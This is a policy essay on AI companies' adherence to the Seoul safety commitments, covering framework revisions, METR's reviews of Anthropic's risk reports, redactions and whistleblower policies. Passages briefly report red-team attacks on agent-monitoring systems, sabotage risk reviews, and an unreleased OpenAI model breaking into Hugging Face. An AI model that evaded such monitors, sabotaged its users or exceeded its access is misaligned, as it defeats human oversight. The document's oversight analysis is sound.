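The letter's three accusations are not equally strong. The signatories say the model card came "a month" after the release, but it came after 22 days. That was late for anyone who wanted to know about the risks before using the model. But paragraph VII sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it provided the promised transparency, though slowly.

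The accusation about outside testing is weaker still. Under paragraph I, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", which does not oblige them to give a government institute access before release. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph.

The strongest accusation concerns paragraph VIII, on which the letter mainly relies. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models, and an unexplained reference to "third party external testers" does not do that. Google could have met the requirement with one sentence, even one admitting that no government had tested the model before release. It took about five months and an open letter for the public to learn that no government had done so.

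Google's argument that the release was experimental is unconvincing. The danger from a model depends on what it can do and who can use it, and anyone with an internet connection could use this one. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so a company can dispute what counts as deployment. But if calling a release experimental were enough to exempt it, a company could avoid most of its reporting duties by never calling a model finished.

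### How frameworks have changed

Companies also have to report changes to the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". They argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or weakened it.

A change log lets readers see when a company weakened its framework and judge its reasons, but it does not stop the company from doing so. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who know its systems well. Later that month, it released its first models that required the safeguards for this level of danger. The company called the change minor, explaining that only a few employees could steal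 a model and that the biological threat it feared came mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected one.

In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed the threshold in its policy on novel chemical and biological weapons. The policy had covered models that could "significantly help" people make such weapons. It now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. Three months later, it reported that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

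The new threshold may be better, because a model that saves an expert team some time is less dangerous than one that replaces an expert the team could not hire. But Mowshowitz argues that a company should be much more reluctant to loosen a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and should sometimes accept the drawbacks of a threshold that now looks too strict. He no longer takes the frameworks literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way around it.

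### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The biggest revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026. GovAI explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company now lists most of those stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

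Anthropic revised its framework mainly because of competition. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, so the framework now describes the kind of argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

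Two promises to delay remain, both for models that can dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

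Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest and a promise would be most useful. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it is free to pause in that case. It writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it hasn't promised to.

In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties, including the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company has promised to grade its progress publicly. Without these changes, the public might never have learned about the contractors. Version 3.0 gave outsiders more information about Anthropic's risks but less assurance about what the company would do if those risks became too high.

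Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that its commitments were firmer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replies that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

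Karnofsky is right that the warning was in the small print for anyone to read. But Anthropic benefited while people thought the promise was firmer than it was. A company that knows people are relying on a promise it may withdraw should correct them before it withdraws it.

### Similar exits at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies had made their promises depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

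Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because safeguards protect society much less if only some companies use them. This promise is weaker than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not set out comparable steps it would take before relying on this condition.

In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest risk level. But a model reached that level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a competitor already offered an equally dangerous model, Meta's might not reach that level, so the promise could weaken without Meta revising it. Meta has since replaced that framework.

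The argument about competitors has some force, because one company's pause does little good if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow the whole industry to weaken its standards. Critics can reasonably ask for an exit clause that is narrow, requires evidence and leaves a public record, and OpenAI's comes closest to that.

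### Whether the preamble permits these changes

In paragraph IV, companies promise to hold back a model if safeguards cannot make it safe enough, with no exception for what competitors do. Reserving the right to continue anyway is hard to reconcile with that promise, so a company that does this has its best defence in the preamble.

The preamble provides a fairly good argument that companies may revise the promise to stop. It allows their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, and the promise is in paragraph IV. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its framework publicly and explained its reasons at length, as the preamble requires.

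Anthropic's argument about competition faces two objections. First, the preamble explains that approaches may change because of "the evolving state of the science", and a competitor's carelessness does not change the science. Anthropic's finding that fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid fits this explanation much better. Second, the preamble allows changes only to how companies meet the three outcomes. The first outcome is that they "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", and a company that released a model with a severe risk it could not control would not be meeting it, whatever its competitors had done.

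The wording therefore probably allows a company to remove a promise to pause from its framework. It offers much less support for then releasing a model too dangerous for the company's safeguards, and none for making unexplained changes. If Stelling and colleagues are right that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification, those revisions are more likely than version 3.0 to have broken the Seoul commitments.

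## How outsiders are involved in judging risk and adherence

Google's silence about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro was a problem mainly because of paragraph VIII. In it, the signatories promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks of a company's models and in judging whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The outsiders can be governments, academics, civil society or the public.

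### A company can answer "nobody"

Signatories promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose chief technology officer checks her own work, could comply by publishing three short sentences saying that no outsider helps assess its models, has advised it on its framework, or checks whether it follows that framework. Publishing nothing would break the promise. If Larkfield only described some outside testers, it would cover the assessment of its models but still owe an explanation of the other two points.

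In the text that AGORA reproduces, paragraph VIII is stricter than paragraph VII in one respect, because it omits paragraph VII's exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. A company may have good reasons to keep an evaluator's findings secret, but it's much harder to think of one for hiding whether it has an evaluator.

Outsiders also appear in four other places in the commitments, usually with softer wording.

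| Place | What companies promise | How they qualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | To have outsiders attack their models, and to reward outsiders who report flaws | No qualification |
| Paragraph I | To consider the results of outside evaluations, including by home governments | "should", "as appropriate" |
| Paragraph II | To set thresholds with input from trusted actors | "should"; home governments only "as appropriate" |
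| Paragraph VII | To share details too sensitive for the public with trusted actors | "should", "as appropriate" |
| Paragraph VIII | To explain how outsiders take part | "if at all" |

Paragraph I requires very little, because a company with no results from outside evaluations has nothing to consider. Paragraph II requires more. Its words "as appropriate" seem to apply only to home governments, so a company that took no outside advice on its thresholds did not do what it had agreed it should. The preamble is firmer still, because it lists outside red-teaming among the practices that the companies committed to implement.

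Larkfield's three sentences would therefore satisfy paragraph VIII while admitting that the company had neglected paragraph II and the preamble. Drawing out such admissions is probably the most useful thing about paragraph VIII, but the prospect of making one also gives a company like Larkfield a reason to write something vague instead.

### Testing models before release

So far, outsiders have mostly been involved in assessing risk. Typically, a company gives an evaluator access to a model shortly before release, and the evaluator tests what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their releases and published summaries in June and September 2026.

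Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute, do similar work. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. But these arrangements are also voluntary, and a signatory can leave the institutes out or involve them late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Private evaluators also test the systems around a model. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies had strong reasons to make these systems secure, so the findings are decent evidence, though from only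 two exercises, that outsiders notice things insiders miss.

Testing a model just before release comes too late for some dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public gets them, and was later proved right when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that was not tied to a release. It examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part, might act against the companies' wishes. All four are signatories, and each could cite the pilot in answer to the first part of paragraph VIII.

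### Who controls access and publication

An outside evaluator can examine only what the company lets it see, and often needs the company's permission to publish. The terms can differ a lot, even for the same company and evaluator in the same autumn.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made some small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

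A company's veto over publication makes a review harder to trust even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the company has allowed and cannot tell whether it blocked others. Evaluators might also soften a draft knowing the company could block it, and a statement about redactions would not reveal that.

METR had better terms for the work it published in November. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Readers could then at least give less weight to that finding.

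Anthropic has changed its general approach to outside evaluation. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It had signed a White House pledge in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

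Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. So it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible compromise if the evaluators are competent and independent, since the public has to trust them about much of the evidence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access.

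An evaluator's independence is partly financial. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but accepted free tokens for using Anthropic's models. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

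But METR also depends on the companies for access, which donors can't provide. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR's reviews of Anthropic are blunt enough to suggest that this hasn't silenced it, though a smaller or poorer organisation might find it harder to be blunt.

The companies also have reasons to be careful. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a small non-profit that holds several AI companies' secrets is an obvious target, and a company could reasonably ask about its security before sharing more.

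A company could settle some of these questions in advance by promising in its framework not to interfere with what outsiders find. None of the twelve published frameworks makes this promise, and Stelling and colleagues, who assessed them for the non-profit SaferAI, scored every company zero on this criterion.

The researchers scored written commitments, not behaviour, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company behaved badly. Anthropic, for example, did not interfere with the conclusions of the misalignment review, though it had never promised not to. But a written promise would be worth having when a finding is embarrassing, because that is when a company is most tempted to interfere.

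Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight of safety decisions was "largely absent" from the frameworks. They calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on risk governance, which includes audit and transparency. The median company scored 20%, and this gap was wider than in any other part of their assessment. They suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis still have to be invented.

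### Outside comment on frameworks

The second part of paragraph VIII concerns the quality of the framework itself. Many outsiders have views on this, including SaferAI, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute. But they mostly work from published documents, and publishing a document that outsiders later criticise does not involve them in the process. A company would involve them by asking for their views before adopting a framework, or by replying to their criticisms and explaining what it had changed.

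OpenAI asked for outside views on the experiments it was running under its Preparedness Framework on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. In October 2025 METR published an account of its recommendations and how OpenAI had responded to them. Such an account lets readers see whether the advice had any effect. A similar account could cover a company's thresholds, on which paragraph II already expects it to take advice.

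Suppose the company with the ten mock waterworks had asked a water engineer whether three break-ins was a sensible limit, and she had replied that it was far too high because one real break-in would be a disaster. If the company published her answer with its reasons for keeping the limit, readers could judge which argument was better. If it wrote only that it had "consulted experts", readers would learn almost nothing, although the company could claim to have explained how outsiders were involved.

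That consultation takes time and that outsiders often disagree with each other are weak reasons for companies not to publish the advice they did receive, though both are fair objections to consultation itself.

### External audits

Outsiders have done least on the third part, judging whether a company follows its own framework. An external auditor would compare what the company did with what it had promised, as an internal auditor would, but would work for a separate organisation.

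G42 has pledged an external audit every year. Its framework dates from February 2025, so the first should have been due by early 2026. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its main procedures. Neither company seems to have published a result. This doesn't necessarily break either pledge, since a company can commission an audit without publishing it, but an unpublished audit gives the public no more assurance than no audit at all.

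The limit on Anthropic's review matters because a company could follow every step and still make a bad decision. If the waterworks company hired a reviewer on the same terms, the reviewer could confirm that staff had run the test, written up the result and sent it to the right executive before the release. The reviewer could not object that the executive had relied on a flimsy argument to approve a model that broke into four waterworks.

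Procedural reviews are still worth having. They are cheap and need little technical expertise, and two different reviewers should usually reach the same answer. They would also catch lapses like the one Anthropic reported in 2024, when it finished some tests three days late. But nearly all the hard questions under a safety framework, such as whether the safeguards are strong enough or whether a model has reached a vaguely worded threshold, require someone to look at the evidence and make a judgement.

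METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to an outside check on adherence. METR asks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, which is a different question from whether the company followed its policy. The two questions overlapped in November 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic, March to May 2026

METR's first review of the year concerned sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved the report in some places.

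The review of May 2026 was much harsher. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but not with the reasoning behind it. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

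Most of METR's complaints were about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that people answer such questions badly, as its own earlier research had shown. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as a "no".

The most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument covered only the full automation of research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it, which could also be dangerous. This criticism now looks sound, because by the autumn the argument was about this kind of partial speed-up.

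METR published two versions of its May review. The original covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the updated one covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR recommended reading the original. Publishing the original review is good practice for any reviewer, because otherwise a company can fix its mistakes before publication without the public learning how weak its first argument was.

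The review also did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave some evidence out of the Risk Report, which is one of the main things outsiders would want to know under paragraph VII. Anthropic's case depended heavily on this unpublished evidence, such as the results of its internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR did consider whether the cuts were justified, and found that on balance they were.

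### The autumn assessment

METR's next assessment went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got better access than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and did not use them.

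METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a 1.3-fold or 3-fold speed-up, and not everyone on the team agreed with the main estimate.

Most of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish comes from an index combining many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. A reader with only the published numbers could accept that Anthropic had sped up but doubt that its pace had doubled.

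The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. "Nearly twice as fast" and "twice as fast" therefore have different consequences under the policy, even though no available measurement can distinguish them.

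### What METR found in the August Risk Report

In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident of this in the private version, which METR had read. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

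METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This criticism is fair. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, and the company had some reason to think that guess was high. But someone reading the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely under the threshold, when the private version would have led them to conclude that nobody could be sure. The change in wording did not protect any secret that a competitor could use.

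METR published its formal verdict on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although nobody had called the review an audit, it was an outside check on how a company had applied a rule in its own framework, which is what the third part of paragraph VIII is about.

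Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project and was speaking for herself, went further, concluding from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from its current models.

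METR's review let people outside Anthropic see, five days before the announcement, why the earlier answer was doubtful. Crediting METR with the change itself would be too generous, since Anthropic was already close to its own threshold and had legal reasons to be frank with investors.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. The evidence was another matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra notes that this included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was missing too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that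 builds better AI.)

Anthropic said it had redacted confidential details that could help its competitors speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, made the same argument in public. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing details of how to speed it up would add to that danger, and paragraph VII's exception for risk could apply. But the same details are also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. The company would want to hide them even if they were harmless, so outsiders can't infer much from its decision to withhold them.

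METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers who trust METR have learned something valuable, but those who don't have only the benchmark figures, which are compatible with a speed-up of 1.1.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Under Paragraph VII, Anthropic could take the less drastic step of sharing the evidence privately with its home government. A government body with the expertise to read the unredacted evidence could then tell the public whether it agreed with METR, without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

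## Staff reporting channels, which the commitments leave out

METR could examine only the evidence that Anthropic agreed to show it. Employees see much more in their ordinary work and may be the first to know that their company has skipped a test or ignored a bad result. The Seoul commitments do not mention employees who raise concerns, although two phrases come close.

### What the text says about reporting and insiders

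In the list of best practices, as AGORA reproduces it, the companies promise to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". A third party is someone outside the company, such as a security researcher who earns a reward for reporting a way around a model's safeguards. An employee who learns that the company never ran its biological weapons test is not a third party, and reward schemes don't usually cover missing tests.

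The other phrase does concern staff, but as a security risk. The companies promise to invest in "insider threat safeguards" to protect their model weights from employees who might steal or leak them. These safeguards are sensible, but they can work against whistleblowers, because the access logs used to catch a thief could also identify an employee who copied a test report to show a regulator.

Like the commitments, the British government's 2023 paper on safety processes covered reporting by outside researchers more fully than reporting by staff. In the passage on internal accountability, the government suggested several checks on decision-makers but no way for staff to raise a concern. Elsewhere, it advised companies to give security researchers a "legal safe harbour" so that they could report vulnerabilities without risking a lawsuit. The same chapter discussed employees mainly as people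 to screen, train and monitor.

### Whether "internal accountability" implies a channel

Paragraph VI can reasonably be read as already requiring a reporting channel. The companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, "including by" setting up accountability frameworks, so they might need measures beyond those listed. People also can't hold a manager to account for a breach they never hear about. At Larkfield, an engineer who saw the chief technology officer play down a bad result would have nobody else to tell.

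The argument against reading paragraph VI as requiring a staff reporting channel is mostly about the wording. The companies mentioned reporting by outsiders but not by staff, which suggests that they did not mean to promise it. A company could also find breaches in other ways, such as internal audit. And few signatories put a channel in their safety frameworks, so most do not seem to have read the paragraph as requiring one.

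The second argument is the better reading of the text, so a company without a channel has not clearly broken paragraph VI. But the first argument better describes what accountability needs, and such a company would have trouble showing that its arrangements work. If a channel is part of internal accountability, then under paragraph VII companies should also be open with the public about how theirs works, and a secret whistleblowing policy falls short.

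The companies may have thought a pledge on staff reporting channels unnecessary, since many large employers already have hotlines for fraud and harassment. But those hotlines do not obviously cover a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. In May 2024, a company that ignored its framework would usually not have broken the law, so an employee who reported it could not count on ordinary whistleblower protection. The signatories could have addressed this in one clause promising not to punish anyone who reports in good faith that the company has broken its commitments.

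### Why staff are the main source of evidence

Suppose the company with the ten mock waterworks runs its test five times. The model gets into four of the waterworks on most runs but only two on the last, and the company publishes the last result. Outsiders would see a model below the threshold of three. An external evaluator might get a different result but could not know about the four discarded runs. The testers would know about them, and so might the manager who told them to repeat the test.

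LawAI, which researches law and AI policy, makes this point more broadly, arguing that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. It accepts that governments can gather information in other ways, such as pre-release evaluations and third-party audits. But both depend on what the company hands over, and an employee can reveal that it left something out.

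Reporting channels only help with problems that staff have noticed. Anthropic, for example, could not have learned through a hotline that its biological weapons filters were off for contractors until somebody noticed.

Employees can also mistake a disagreement for a breach. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is fair when the question is whether safeguards are strong enough, because experts can differ on that. It is much less relevant when an employee reports that nobody ran a required test, which is the kind of report outsiders most need.

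### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn" letter

OpenAI's terms for departing staff became public in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute describes disputes over non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company, and equity clawback clauses, which let it take back their shares. Former employees are usually freer to speak than current ones because they have no job to lose, but these terms put their shares at risk.

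OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, a month earlier. A company can evidently invite staff to raise concerns while discouraging former staff from repeating them in public.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that became known as the "right to warn" letter. According to Computer Weekly, some of them feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry". They asked AI companies to:

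- stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks
- provide an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns
- support a culture in which current and former staff can criticise the company openly
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last demand is the most contentious. Confidential details about a model could help an attacker or a competitor, and an employee who publishes them and turns out to be wrong can't take them back. The letter's signers accepted that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and wanted publication to be a last resort. But the employee would normally be the one to judge whether the other routes have failed. Paragraph VII raises the same difficulty, because there the company judges which of its own secrets deserve protection.

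The letter came too late to influence the Seoul text. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments in February 2025, eight months after the letter, but they agreed to the same eight paragraphs, which don't mention staff.

Some companies responded. In July 2024 Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. According to AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the revelations about its exit terms.

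### The channels that companies promised

Anthropic and G42 make the best promises on staff reporting in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored both companies 90% for "speak-up culture" in their assessment for SaferAI.

Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them report to one or more board members if the concern was about the officer's own conduct. Otherwise, a complaint about a release could go first to the officer, who also approves releases. Anthropic was the only company to promise in its framework not to use non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

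G42 promised defined channels for reporting security incidents and compliance issues, an anonymous option for employees, and a prompt response to their reports. Microsoft scored 75% for opening its existing channels to concerns about the framework, with anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI, which also scored 75%, promised to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

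OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not rule out retaliation. Nvidia scored 10%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, Magic and Naver scored zero. (The paper's text counts eight companies at 10% or lower, but its table shows these seven.)

### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

Frameworks that promise staff a reporting channel usually do so in a sentence or two. OpenAI's separate thirteen-page policy shows how much the details matter.

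OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety as one type of violation, so a concern had to involve a broken law, regulation or company policy. Under the January 2026 revision, staff can also report weak safeguards, gaps in testing or new risks from a model's capabilities, even if nobody has broken a rule. The company also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example. AIWI had given OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version, though the company said it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived.

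OpenAI has a weaker process for "AI safety concerns", the broader category, than for "misconduct", which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and states that it is not a formal investigation.

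If staff at the waterworks company deliberately skipped a test, a colleague's report under these rules would probably lead to an investigation. If they forgot the test, or argued that the framework did not require it, the report could go through the weaker route. But the colleague may not know which happened, and finding out is one of the main purposes of an investigation.

OpenAI tells staff that they can always go to outside authorities without informing the company first, but it gives them much less freedom to go to the press. The policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the revision that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The company cites national security as a reason, which is a reasonable concern about model weights or methods of attack but a much weaker one about the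 fact that a test never took place. OpenAI has therefore accepted the letter's request for an anonymous channel but not its last demand.

### How good the policies are

The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies, seven of them signatories, for its July 2026 report card. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy by early June. Google and Meta described theirs in answers to the institute's survey, and Meta said it was developing another procedure for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its framework. Mistral said it had a policy but did not publish it. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey.

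The institute then rated each policy on 29 criteria, drawn partly from an international standard and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It gave a zero wherever it had no information. The table compares the institute's average scores with SaferAI's scores for the frameworks. A dash means the company was not assessed.

| Signatory | Speak-up promises in the framework | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Full policy public by June 2026 |
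|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | Yes |
| G42 | 90% | – | – |
| Microsoft | 75% | – | – |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | No |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 10% | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 5.6 | No |
| Meta | 0% | 4.7 | No |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver | 0% | – | – |
| Mistral AI | – | 0.5 | No |
| Z.ai | – | 0.0 | No |

The two columns of scores differ because they measure different things. Google's framework says nothing about reporting concerns, but the company has a fairly detailed policy elsewhere. xAI made a good promise in its framework but gave the institute little evidence of the procedures behind it. A policy like Google's would help an xAI employee with a concern more than xAI's promise does, as long as the employee had access to the policy.

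The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which lets investigators ask a person questions without learning who they are, but OpenAI's policy promises this through the Integrity Line. Full marks there would raise the company's average to about 5.6. On the other hand, OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback quickly, although it sets those deadlines only for misconduct.

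The pattern across the companies is more reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all got full marks for protecting people who report a breach of the company's safety framework. They scored much lower on what happens after a report. None promised to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation, and only Google had anything like a right of appeal. Anthropic got zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, perhaps because its framework provided a route to the board only for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

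All nine companies also scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. They could publish how many reports they received, how many were anonymous, how long the investigations took and what changed as a result. One campaigner told Transformer, an AI news site, that he looks for this second level of transparency once a company has published its policy. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so it is clearly feasible. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff don't trust a policy enough to use it or simply haven't needed it.

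### How companies have treated critics

The institute's reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, considering its policy reasonable on paper but undermined by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir called *Careless People*. Meta began emergency arbitration, claiming she had broken the terms she signed when she left. The resulting order forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either. US labour authorities had earlier ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal.

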